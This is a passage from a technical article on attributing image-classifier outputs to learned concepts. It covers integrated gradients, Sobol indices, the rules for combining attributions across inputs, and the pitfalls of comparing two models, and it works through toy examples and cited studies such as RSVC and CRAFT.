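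s(u) = b + Σᵢ uᵢrᵢ, with rᵢ = wᵢ·v

where wᵢ is the direction of concept i. The number rᵢ is the concept's readout weight. It says how much one unit of the concept adds to the logit, and it is the same for every photo. In the invented network, the readout weights for the St Bernard score are 7 for a dog's face and 0 for grass.

The gradient with respect to uᵢ is rᵢ everywhere, so its average along a path is also rᵢ, and most of the methods reduce to simple formulas. The table uses a zero baseline and includes three more methods that Fel and colleagues adapted from pixels to concepts. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the coefficients with added noise, VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, and RISE averages the output over random masks that leave concept i intact.

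| Method | Score of concept i |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input, ablation | uᵢrᵢ |
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | rᵢ |
| VarGrad | 0 |
| RISE | b + ½(Σⱼ uⱼrⱼ + uᵢrᵢ) |
| Total Sobol index | (uᵢrᵢ)² / Σⱼ (uⱼrⱼ)² |

The Sobol formula follows from the independence of the masks. Each concept adds (uᵢrᵢ)²/12 to the variance of the output, and the factor of 1/12 cancels when this is divided by the total variance. Fel and colleagues derive the other formulas in an appendix, but their formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of ½. With that factor, the attributions would sum to only half the change in output, whereas completeness requires them to sum to all of it.

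Fel and colleagues use these formulas to prove two theorems about the penultimate layer. They assume that the output is a logit, that the activation is exactly uW, and that removing a concept means setting its coefficient to zero.

In Theorem 3.1, Fel and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, gradient times input, ablation and RISE all give the optimal order of concepts for deletion and insertion tests. These tests remove or add concepts in order of importance and track the output. An order is optimal if no other order lowers the logit faster in deletion or raises it faster in insertion. The proof uses matroid theory, but the idea is simple. Removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their values of uᵢrᵢ, so the best n concepts to remove are always the n with the largest values.

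The theorem extends to any method with φᵢ ≥ φⱼ whenever uᵢrᵢ ≥ uⱼrⱼ. As written, this condition is also met by a method that scores every concept the same, as VarGrad does here, so it needs to exclude ties between concepts that contribute unequally.

Theorem 3.2 concerns C-μFidelity. To compute it, the analyst removes random sets of concepts, all of the same size, and correlates the fall in the output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores. The same four methods are optimal, with a correlation of exactly 1. Any score of the form c·uᵢrᵢ + d with a positive c gives this correlation, so both theorems hold despite the stray ½.

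The plain gradient isn't among the four because it leaves out the coefficient, so a concept absent from the photo can still rank first. Sobol indices rank concepts by the absolute value of uᵢrᵢ. If one concept adds 3 to the logit and another subtracts 5, the Sobol ranking puts the second one first, and deleting it would raise the logit.

Attributions are optimal only relative to the dictionary. Even a dictionary that leaves out half of the activation has optimal attributions, because both theorems start from the rebuilt activation.

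### Do RSVC's 30 steps matter?

Kondapaneni and colleagues calculate importance for concepts from the penultimate layer. In a ResNet, only a single linear layer and softmax come after it. If the output is a logit, 30 steps and one step both give the coefficient times the readout weight. If the output is a probability, the calculation includes softmax, so the number of steps can change the result a great deal.

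The paper describes the head's output as logits in the section on the replacement test, but as prediction probabilities in the appendix on integrated gradients. The README that Kondapaneni and colleagues published with their code gives the commands for running the comparisons but doesn't specify the output.

The difference can be large. Suppose the invented network has a second class, lawn mower, whose logit is a weighted sum of the three units with weights −1, 1 and 1. The readout weights for this class are −1 for a dog's face and 4 for grass. The photo of the dog indoors, with one unit of dog's face and no grass, gets a St Bernard logit of 7 and a lawn mower logit of −1. With only these two classes, the probability of St Bernard is 0.9997, compared with 0.5 at the zero baseline, where both logits are 0.

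| Output for the dog indoors | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| St Bernard logit | 7 | 7 |
| St Bernard probability | 0.003 | 0.50 |

The model's predicted probability is already close to 1, so a little more or less of the dog's face hardly changes it. Gradient times input therefore gives the concept almost no credit, while integrated gradients credits it with the whole rise from 0.5.

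In the comparison of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, integrated gradients took 11.5 of the roughly 20 hours of computing time. If Kondapaneni and colleagues used logits, they could have obtained the same numbers with almost no computation by multiplying each coefficient by its readout weight.

Vision transformers may be an exception even with logits. The last layer Kondapaneni and colleagues list for these models is the final transformer block, and the standard design has a normalisation step between that block and the linear layer. Normalisation rescales every activation to the same spread, so halving all the coefficients has almost no effect on its output. If RSVC's head includes this step, the logit stays nearly constant along most of the line and changes abruptly close to the zero baseline. With thirty evenly spaced steps, the estimate of that change could easily be inaccurate,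 and the completeness check would then fail.

### Choosing the output

A logit is the easiest output to attribute, but a single logit doesn't determine the decision. If a concept adds 5 to the logit of every class, it gets an attribution of 5 for each class but has no effect on any prediction.

Probabilities avoid this problem because they depend only on differences between logits. But they saturate, and their attributions can be hard to interpret. The photo of the dog on a lawn has one unit of dog's face and two of grass, which gives both classes a logit of 7. The probability of St Bernard is therefore 0.5, the same as at the baseline. Integrated gradients attributes +2 to the dog's face and −2 to grass. These sum to 0, the actual change in probability, but each is larger in magnitude than 1, the most a probability can change.

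A third choice is the margin, which is one class's logit minus another's. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use it to explain why a model prefers one class, the target, to another, the foil. They apply integrated gradients to the margin, with a zero baseline. Since they work in the penultimate layer, where both logits are linear, each attribution reduces to

φᵢ = uᵢ × (rᵢ for the target − rᵢ for the foil)

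For the dog on a lawn, with St Bernard as the target and lawn mower as the foil, the dog's face scores 1 × (7 + 1) = 8 and grass scores 2 × (0 − 4) = −8. Grass has no importance for the St Bernard logit, but it cancels the entire advantage from the dog's face.

Visser and colleagues also split each attribution into the concept's effects through the target's logit and through the foil's logit. For the dog's face, the two parts are 7 and 1. For grass, they are 0 and −8, so grass acts only by raising the logit for lawn mower.

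They tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 10 concepts per class from non-negative matrix factorisation. Their main example compares beagle with English foxhound, two breeds that the model often confuses. They took the dictionary from the beagle class and compared the margin attributions with CRAFT's importance scores for beagle. Concept 9 was important for beagle in general but much less so for telling the two breeds apart. Concept 2 favoured the foxhound and mattered more for the pair than for beagle in general. This contrast comes partly from the measures, since CRAFT's Sobol indices can't be negative and so can't show that a concept favours the foxhound.

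The split into two parts helps explain why the model confuses beagles with foxhounds. Several concepts raised both logits together, so most of their effect cancelled in the margin. More of the beagle concepts clearly favoured beagle when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagles less often.

Visser and colleagues then removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. Removing concepts ranked by margin moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ranking by general class importance was clearest for concepts that favour the foil, as one would expect, because a ranking for a single class isn't designed to find evidence for a different class.

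Another test asked whether the top contrastive concepts affect only the chosen pair or also broader categories, such as dogs against everything else. For 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts and calculated

specificity = (change in pair margin) / (change in pair margin + change in group margin)

using absolute changes and a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A value of 0.5 means that the pair and the group changed equally. Specificity was lower for close pairs such as beagle and foxhound when the group was dogs or carnivores, and it tended to rise as the foil became less related to the target or the group became broader. So even the concepts that best separate a beagle from a foxhound are partly evidence that the animal is a dog.

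The dictionary comes from the target class alone, so a pattern that appears only on foxhounds may be missing from the beagle dictionary and get no credit. Visser and colleagues suggest trying shared dictionaries. They also advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the factorisation doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly. Their tests support the direction and ranking of the attributions better than the magnitudes.

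The right output to attribute depends on the comparison. If one model labels a photo beagle and the other labels it foxhound, the margin between those two classes captures the disagreement directly. A general survey of what each model uses to recognise beagles has no single class to contrast with beagle, so the beagle logit is the more natural choice.

### Choosing the baseline

A zero baseline suits non-negative coefficients, where zero means that the concept is absent. In other dictionaries, zero can mean something else. For example, if a method subtracts the average activation before looking for directions, setting every coefficient to zero rebuilds that average. The attributions then explain how a photo differs from a typical one.

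With non-negative matrix factorisation, setting all coefficients to zero reconstructs an all-zero activation, which the model may never produce for a real photo. This doesn't affect attributions for a linear head, because its gradient is the same everywhere. For a non-linear head, the average gradient is partly computed at activations unlike any the head was trained on.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution even when the head is linear. In the three St Bernard pictures, the dog's-face coefficients are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. For the dog on a lawn, the dog's face has an attribution to the St Bernard logit of 1 × 7 = 7 from a zero baseline and (1 − 4/3) × 7 = −2.3 from the average. Both are correct, because the concept raises the logit compared with having no dog's face, but raises it less in this picture than it does on average across the three.

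Expected gradients, a variant that Michiels and colleagues also extend, averages the attributions over many baselines so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary baseline. With a linear head, this gives the same result as using the average of those baselines. The method therefore compares the photo with a typical one, and the analyst still has to choose which photos to average.

When two models are compared, the baseline should at least mean the same thing in both. If zero represents a concept's absence in one model's dictionary and the average photo in the other's, the concept could look more important in the first model simply because its coefficient is further from zero.

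### Choosing the layer

The penultimate layer has clear advantages for attribution because the head is simple and the two theorems apply to logits. Fel and colleagues compared the outputs of four successive blocks of a ResNet-50, using eight attribution methods. Importance scores were generally more faithful towards the end of the network, as measured by deletion, insertion and C-μFidelity.

However, concepts can be harder to understand in late layers. A classifier tends to merge the activations within each class in these layers as it separates the classes, which can blend several patterns into a single concept. To split a confusing concept into sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of patches with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations from an earlier layer.

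Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people a patch that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which of the two it fitted better. Experts and non-experts both chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. A second test, in which participants had to find the one patch out of five that came from a different concept, gave weaker evidence. They were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate for sub-concepts, but the difference was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

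An earlier layer may therefore give clearer concepts but less reliable attributions. The head is no longer linear there, so integrated gradients, gradient times input and ablation can give different attributions even for a logit, as they did in the saturated example. Ablation directly measures how the output would change without a concept, but it requires one extra run of the head for each concept.

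## Combining attributions into one score per concept

Attribution produces a table for each model, with one row per input and one column per concept. To compare models concept by concept, an analyst has to reduce each column to a single score. Several rules are reasonable, and they can rank the same concepts differently.

### Five rules and what they reward

Let φᵢⱼ be the attribution of concept i on input j, and n the number of inputs.

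| Rule | Formula | Which concepts score high |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | (1/n) Σⱼ φᵢⱼ | Those that raise the output on balance |
| Mean absolute value | (1/n) Σⱼ abs(φᵢⱼ) | Those that move the output in either direction |
| Root mean square | √((1/n) Σⱼ φᵢⱼ²) | The same, with extra weight on large effects |
| Maximum | maxⱼ φᵢⱼ | Those that raise the output a lot on at least one input |
| Prevalence | Share of inputs on which concept i has the largest attribution | Those that are often the main evidence |

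Suppose a classifier looks at five photos of one bird species and has three concepts: the beak, water, and the ring that researchers put on a bird's leg to identify it. The invented attributions to the species' score are:

| Concept | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leg ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Water | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

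The five rules turn them into these scores:

| Concept | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Root mean square | Maximum | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Leg ring | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 10 | 1/5 |
| Water | 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 2/5 |

Each concept comes first under at least one rule, alone or tied, and last under at least one other.

The signed mean is the only one of the five scores that preserves completeness. The attributions in the five photos sum to 6, −2, 6, −2 and 12, so the average change in output is 4, which is also the sum of the three signed means. The mean absolute values sum to 7.2, which doesn't correspond to any change in the output. A signed mean has the same units as a single attribution, so an analyst can compare one photo with the class average. In photo 5, for example, the leg ring contributes 10, compared with an average of 2. *Best of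 both worlds* gives this comparison as an advantage of using one method for both single examples and whole classes. The disadvantage of the signed mean is that positive and negative attributions cancel, as they do for water.

The mean absolute value prevents positive and negative attributions from cancelling but discards the direction of the effect. The root mean square does both too, but for a given signed mean it also increases with the variance of the attributions, because its square equals the square of the signed mean plus the variance. The beak and the leg ring have the same signed mean, but the leg ring's attributions vary much more, so its root mean square is more than twice as high.

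*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum. It tests whether concept explanations help a language model predict a text classifier's outputs. For each class, it calculates gradient times input for every concept on the training texts that the classifier assigns to that class, then keeps each concept's highest value. This finds concepts that are rare but decisive. However, each score depends on a single text, which may be atypical. The maximum also hides evidence against a class, since a concept with attributions of −1 and −9 gets a score of −1.

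Fel and colleagues define a concept's prevalence as how often it has the highest attribution. In their example, peel texture was the top concept for 90% of the lemon samples. Prevalence ignores the size of the lead, so a concept that always comes second scores 0. If the bird classifier had a fourth concept with an attribution of 1.9 for every photo, that concept would have a prevalence of 0 but a signed mean nearly as high as the beak's. Prevalence also depends on how negative values are treated. Ranking by absolute attribution would raise water's prevalence to 4/5 and lower the beak's to 0.

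Fel and colleagues pair prevalence with reliability, the model's accuracy on inputs that share a top concept. For lemons, a concept for piles of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%. So a concept can be important to the model and still lead it to the wrong answer, and an importance score alone doesn't show when this happens.

TCAV combines gradients instead of attributions. *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for the interpretability library Captum, describes combining them by either sign or magnitude. The sign-based score is the share of inputs on which a little more of the concept would raise the output. With a linear head, the gradient is the same for every input, so this share can only be 0 or 1.

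### The unstated step in RSVC

Kondapaneni and colleagues give a formula for the attributions of one patch, then refer to a single importance value for each class and concept. They don't explain how they combine the patch values into one, either in the paper or in the README for their code. Their attribution code is based on the Xplique library, whose documentation, from Fel and colleagues, describes a function that returns one Sobol index per concept, for a whole set of images or for a single image. This doesn't show how RSVC combines its patch values, because RSVC uses integrated gradients instead of Sobol indices. Anyone who wants to reproduce RSVC's importance scores should check the source code to see how the patch values are combined.

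With RSVC, the signed mean and the mean absolute value of a concept's attributions differ at most in sign if the head is linear and the output is a logit. RSVC's coefficients are never negative and its baseline is zero, so all the attributions then have the sign of the concept's readout weight. Attributions with mixed signs, like those in the row for water, can occur if the output is a probability among three or more classes, because the effect of a concept then depends on which other classes are competitive for that photo.

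Even with a linear head, the choice between a mean and a maximum would determine whether the leg ring scores the same as the beak or five times as much.

### How often a concept appears and how strongly the model uses it

With a linear head and a zero baseline, each attribution is the coefficient times the readout weight rᵢ. The readout weight is the same for every input, so it can move outside the sum:

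(1/n) Σⱼ uᵢⱼrᵢ = rᵢ × (1/n) Σⱼ uᵢⱼ

The signed mean is therefore the readout weight times the average coefficient. The average coefficient can be split further. Let fᵢ be the share of inputs in which the concept is present, and mᵢ its average coefficient in those inputs. Then

signed mean = fᵢ × mᵢ × rᵢ

The product mᵢrᵢ measures strength of use, the concept's average contribution when it is present. The beak has a frequency of 1 and a strength of 2, while the leg ring has a frequency of 1/5 and a strength of 10. Multiplying frequency by strength gives a mean of 2 for both, but the model uses the two concepts very differently. Reporting the frequency and strength alongside the mean takes no extra work and shows this difference.

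The frequency is meaningful only if coefficients can be exactly zero. Non-negative matrix factorisation often produces zeros. In a test by Fel and colleagues on ten ImageNet classes, about 44% of its coefficients for a ResNet-50 were zero. Principal component analysis produced almost none, so an analyst using it would have to choose a threshold for counting a concept as present.

When photos are cut into patches, a concept's frequency also depends on how much of each photo it covers. Suppose that each photo is cut into 16 patches, as in RSVC, and that the beak appears in one patch and water in eight. If each concept adds 8 to the score of every patch that contains it, the mean over all patches is 0.5 for the beak and 4 for water. The means differ only because water covers a larger area. An analyst who wants to know how strongly the model responds to a beak could take the highest attribution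 within each photo and then average over photos, which gives 8 for both concepts.

The baseline can also change what the scores measure. Suppose the head is linear and the baseline is the average coefficient over the same inputs. Every attribution is then the readout weight rᵢ times the coefficient's deviation from its average. These deviations sum to zero, so the signed mean is 0 for every concept, however much the model relies on it. The root mean square is |rᵢ| times the coefficient's standard deviation. In the bird example, the root mean square would be 4 for the leg ring but 0 for the beak, because the beak contributes equally to every photo.

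Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measure frequency and strength separately in vision transformers. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of a transformer that process each token on its own). Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and to later ones. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t in a later layer has the weight

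w = (sum of what s writes to the layers between them) · (the direction that t reads)

This global weight depends only on the trained transcoder, not on any particular image. Chen and colleagues found that it can be large even for two features that are rarely active together, so they multiply it by the share of inputs on which both are active:

combined weight = (co-activation frequency) × w

The structure resembles the formula for the signed mean, with one factor from the data and one from the model. However, the weight connects two features instead of a feature and an output, and the frequency ignores how active the features are.

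Chen and colleagues tested the combination on 50 random ImageNet classes by replacing the ten highest-ranked features for each class with their average activations. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by global weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
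| Top ten by combined weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined weight found the most influential features in all three models. Its advantage is clear for CLIP and the supervised transformer. For DINO it is only 5 percentage points over the global weight, and replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so differences of that size may be noise. The test also favours a score that includes frequency, because it measures average accuracy over a class, and a feature that is rarely active can't affect that average much.

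Chen and colleagues go back to the separate factors to find shortcuts, which are cues that a model relies on although they aren't part of the object. They search for features with a high global weight but a low co-activation frequency. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, they found graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had also identified. Other features appear in most images of the class but have little weight, probably because other classes share them. A single combined score would hide both patterns. For example, it would rank bird feeders lower because few hummingbird photos contain one.

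However, a high weight with a low frequency is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues attribute some large weights between features that are rarely active together to interference, meaning that the features overlap without any real relation. A legitimate but rare cue, such as the plumage of a young bird, could produce the same pattern. To tell these apart, an analyst would have to remove the feature from images that contain it and see whether the prediction changes.

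### Making scores comparable between two models

Models can differ in the scale of their outputs. If we double all the weights and constants in a classifier's last linear layer, every logit doubles. The model still predicts the same class for every photo, but all its logit attributions are twice as large. A score of 4 in one model and 2 in another therefore doesn't show that the first relies more on the concept. Probabilities have a fixed range, but doubling the logits still changes them, making the model more confident.

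With a zero baseline, attributions don't depend on the scale of the dictionary. Doubling a concept's direction and halving its coefficients changes neither the rebuilt activations nor the attributions. It would double the plain gradients with respect to the coefficients, which is a good reason to combine attributions instead.

To remove the output scale, Poché and colleagues divide each concept's score by the sum of the absolute scores of all concepts for the same class:

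normalised score of concept i = Sᵢ / Σₖ abs(Sₖ)

Here Sᵢ is the score before normalisation. With the maxima from the bird example, the normalised scores are 2/16 = 0.125 for the beak, 0.625 for the leg ring and 0.25 for water. Doubling the logits no longer changes these scores.

A concept's normalised score is its share of the total, so it can change even when the model's use of that concept doesn't. If another model had the same attributions for the beak and water but ignored leg rings, the beak's normalised score would rise from 0.125 to 0.33. An analyst who saw only the normalised scores might conclude that the second model relies more on beaks. The scores from before normalisation are therefore worth keeping, to check whether a difference appears in both.

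Normalised scores also don't show how much of the activations the dictionary fails to reconstruct, because their absolute values add up to 1 within each class however much it leaves out. The amount left out can differ between models. Fel and colleagues measured the relative reconstruction error of non-negative matrix factorisation and found 0.57 for ResNet-50, 0.63 for EfficientNetV2 and 0.75 for MobileNetV2.

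With signed means, an analyst can instead divide by the average change in the original model's output. In the earlier example where rebuilding lowered a St Bernard score from 10 to 8.3, the dog's face would get 0.83 and the remainder 0.17. This version becomes unstable if the average change is close to zero.

The two models also need the same inputs, because a concept's frequency depends on the photos as well as on the model. If only one photo in 50 shows a leg ring, instead of one in five, the signed mean of the leg ring falls from 2 to 0.2 even though the model is the same. The merged set of photos that RSVC uses to compare coefficients can also be used to measure importance. Poché and colleagues' rule takes the maximum over the texts that a classifier assigns to the class. This works within one classifier, but two classifiers would generally assign different texts to the class.

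Even with shared inputs, a small sample can miss a rare concept. A cue that appears in 1% of photos is absent from about 37% of random samples of 100 photos, and its score in those samples is 0 under every rule. Adding inputs can also raise the maximum but never lower it, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

### When a dictionary splits a concept

A larger dictionary may divide one concept among several entries. Suppose the beak concept becomes two entries with the same direction, each with half the coefficient. Each entry then has an attribution of 1 per photo instead of 2, so its signed mean, mean absolute value, root mean square and maximum are all half the original values, even though the model hasn't changed. Prevalence can change more abruptly. If another concept had an attribution of 1.5 in photos 2 and 4, it would now exceed both beak entries, and the beak's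 prevalence would drop from 2/5 to 0.

A dictionary can also split a concept by type of input. One entry might respond to beaks in the first three photos, where the bird faces left, and another to beaks in the last two, where it faces right. The signed means are then 1.2 and 0.8, but both maxima are still 2. Splitting a concept by input therefore leaves the maximum unchanged, although splitting its strength between entries does not.

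In both cases, the signed means of the two entries still add up to the original 2, so an analyst can compare groups of concepts. If one model has a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, and the other has a concept for each, the analyst can add the second model's two scores before comparing. The sum is less informative if the entries have opposite signs, and the other rules don't preserve the total in general. The analyst still has to decide which concepts belong together, which may be difficult with thousands of them.

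Kondapaneni and colleagues use the same number of concepts for every model, so neither model's scores are spread over more concepts than the other's. But one model's concepts may still be more specific than the other's. If a model responds to many different patterns for a class, several of them may have to be merged into one concept, while a model that responds to fewer patterns can have a separate concept for each.

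The number of concepts also affects importance thresholds. Because some of their dictionaries had 500 concepts, Poché and colleagues showed the language model only concepts with an absolute normalised score above 0.05 for at least one class. That threshold is 25 times the average absolute score when there are 500 concepts (0.002), but only half the average when there are 10 (0.1). When dictionaries differ in size, counting how many concepts make up, say, 80% of the total is safer than applying one cutoff to both.

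Poché and colleagues use one dictionary for all classes, whereas RSVC has one for each class. A shared dictionary makes it easy to check whether the same concept matters for several classes. With separate dictionaries, a hundred bird species may have a hundred different entries for a beak, and the analyst would have to match them before judging how important beaks are to the model overall.

### What the scores cost to compute

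Kondapaneni and colleagues break down the computing time for comparing a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Extracting activations (ResNet-50) | 25 min |
| Extracting concepts (ResNet-50) | 33 min |
| Regressions, last layer | 2 h 30 min |
| Matching concepts, all selected layers | 4 h |
| Integrated gradients | 11 h 30 min |
| Evaluating the regressions | 38 min |
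| Total | 19 h 36 min |

Attribution takes about 42 seconds per class, which is 59% of the total time, while the regressions take 9 seconds. Attribution time grows with the number of patches and the number of integration steps. For a logit from a linear head, the closed form avoids nearly all of this time.

When the full calculation is needed, it makes sense to store the attribution of every patch, not just the final score. With 3,200 patches per class, 10 concepts and 1,000 classes, this is 32 million numbers per model, or about 128 megabytes at four bytes each. The analyst can then apply all five rules in seconds and see whether a difference between the models depends on which rule is used.

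## What an average over inputs hides

Two models can have the same importance score for a concept even though one uses it on every photo and the other uses it on only a few. A score can also be zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel.

### When attributions cancel

To see how much the signed mean hides, we can average the positive and negative parts of the attributions separately:

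P = (1/n) Σⱼ max(φⱼ, 0) and N = (1/n) Σⱼ max(−φⱼ, 0)

The signed mean is P − N, and the mean absolute value is P + N. For water in the earlier bird example, P and N are both 1.6, so the signed mean is 0. Reporting P and N side by side takes no extra work and shows both directions.

As we have seen, a concept's attributions uᵢⱼrᵢ all have the sign of its readout weight rᵢ if the head is linear, the output is a fixed class logit, the baseline is zero and the coefficients are never negative. Signs can differ as soon as one of these conditions fails:

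- Some dictionaries, such as those from principal component analysis, have negative coefficients.
- With a baseline uᵢ′ above zero, the attribution is (uᵢⱼ − uᵢ′)rᵢ, which changes sign where the coefficient crosses the baseline.
- If the analyst attributes the logit of whichever class the model predicts, the readout weight changes with the prediction. In the invented network, a dog's face adds 7 to the St Bernard logit but subtracts 1 from the lawn mower logit.
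- A non-linear head can use a concept as evidence for a class in one context and against it in another.

The output s(u) = |u₁ − u₂|, which takes only two ReLU units to compute, is an example of the last case. Integrated gradients gives attributions of 2 and −1 on a photo with coefficients of 2 and 1, and attributions of −1 and 2 on a photo with coefficients of 1 and 2. Over the two photos, each concept's attributions have a signed mean of 0.5 but a mean absolute value of 1.5.

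Probabilities cause the same problem once there are three classes. Suppose that one unit of water adds 2 to the logit for eider (a sea duck), 4 to the logit for gull and 0 to the logit for sparrow. The gradient of the eider probability with respect to the water coefficient is then

2 × p(eider) × (p(sparrow) − p(gull))

If the logits have no constant terms, the order of the classes stays the same along the path from a zero baseline. Water therefore gets a negative attribution on every photo where gull is more probable than sparrow, and a positive one where sparrow is more probable. With only two classes, the sign can't change between photos, because a concept always raises the probability of the same class.

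### Equal averages, different use

Even when no attributions cancel out, equal averages can come from very different behaviour. Suppose a concept's attribution is 2 on each of five photos in model A, but 0 on four of them and 10 on the fifth in model B. Both means are 2, so their difference is 0. But the attributions differ by 2 on four photos and by 8 on the fifth, which is 3.2 on average.

The difference of the averages can never exceed the average of the differences. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the two models' attributions on input j, then

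|mean(a) − mean(b)| = |(1/n) Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)| ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|

because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal only if one model's attribution is at least as high as the other's on every input. Taking mean absolute values first doesn't help, since ||aⱼ| − |bⱼ|| is never larger than |aⱼ − bⱼ|. A large gap between two scores therefore means that the attributions differ at least that much on a typical input, but a small gap tells us little.

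Even comparing the models' full distributions can miss a difference between them. Suppose model C has attributions of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Its mean, maximum and quantiles are the same as model B's, but the two models use the concept on different photos, so their attributions differ by an average of 4 per photo.

To compare attributions photo by photo, the analyst needs the same inputs for both models, the same output on a comparable scale, and a matching concept in the other model. RSVC's merged set of photos provides the shared inputs. The matching concept is harder to find, because RSVC extracts each model's concept dictionary separately. One option is to pair only concepts whose coefficients correlate strongly.

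A crosscoder avoids this difficulty because all its models share one list of features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) trains crosscoders on saved versions of a language model from different stages of training. It uses integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect in each version, so the effects on a given sentence can be compared directly. A ratio of two averaged effects would again hide how the versions differ on individual sentences.

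An analyst who has two lists of attributions but no longer knows which inputs they belong to can still find the lowest average difference that any pairing could produce. To do this, the analyst sorts both lists and pairs their values in order, from smallest to largest. The lowest average difference is 3.2 for models A and B, and 0 for B and C.

### Concepts that the sample misses

A random sample of 100 inputs often misses a concept that appears in 1% of them. It takes 299 inputs to have a 95% chance of including the concept at least once.

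One appearance is also a poor basis for an estimate. Suppose the concept has the same attribution whenever it appears, and none otherwise. In samples of 100, its mean score is then zero 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), correct another 37% of the time, and at least twice too high in the remaining 26%. For a concept with frequency f in a sample of n inputs, the standard error of the mean, as a fraction of the mean itself, is

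√((1 − f) / (f × n))

With f at 1%, it takes about 10,000 inputs to bring this down to 10%.

Comparisons become less reliable when each model is tested on a separate sample. If two identical models were each tested on a different random sample of 100 inputs, the concept would appear in only one of the samples 46% of the time, and the models would seem to differ.

Searching for the concept usually takes less compute than enlarging the sample. The analyst can calculate the concept's coefficients for a large pool of inputs, which doesn't require gradients, and run the attribution only on inputs where the concept is present. Multiplying the average attribution on those inputs by the concept's frequency in the pool gives the mean over the whole pool. This only works for concepts in the dictionary, and the dictionary probably doesn't include patterns that were too rare for the extraction sample.

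### Several strategies within one class

A class average also merges photos that the model recognises in different ways. Fel and colleagues separate these photos with a strategic cluster graph. They describe each photo by its list of concept attributions, calculated with integrated gradients, and place the photos on a plane with the UMAP algorithm, which tends to put photos with similar lists close together. Each point's colour shows the concept with the highest attribution. Two photos can be neighbours because the model classified them on similar evidence, even if their activations differ.

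For the class "espresso" in a ResNet-50, the most common top concept was the coffee in the cup. For other photos, it was foam, latte art, a transparent cup or the cup's handle. For "lemon", the top concepts were peel texture, the shape of a lemon wedge, piles of round, yellow objects, and green objects hanging on a tree. The graph also helped explain mistakes. The model classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as one because of its wedge shape.

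If there are no ties, every photo has exactly one top concept. The overall accuracy then follows from each concept's prevalence (how often it comes first) and reliability (the model's accuracy when it does):

overall accuracy = Σᵢ prevalenceᵢ × reliabilityᵢ

An average over inputs can hide a weak strategy. Piles of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%, but peel texture came first in 90% of the lemon samples, so the piles came first in at most 10%. Their errors therefore lower the overall accuracy by at most 6 percentage points.

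When comparing two models, an analyst could mark the photos that only one model gets right and check whether they fall into one cluster. A UMAP plot can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so it is safer to confirm any grouping on the attributions themselves.

### One average for two mechanisms

Research on language models measures more clearly how averaging merges strategies. Researchers often attribute a model's output to edges, the connections between components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens. They average each edge's attributions over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest averages, which together form a circuit. A common attribution method is EAP-IG, which adapts integrated gradients to edges. The averaging step is the same as for concepts, although an edge is not a concept.

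Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two tasks on purpose. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They measured faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit's edges work normally. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with circuits made of the top 5% of edges, the results were:

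| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task's prompts, which suggests that the model handles the tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture worked on both, so its high faithfulness did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

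A single task can contain such a mixture too. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the syntax or the number of people in a sentence, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

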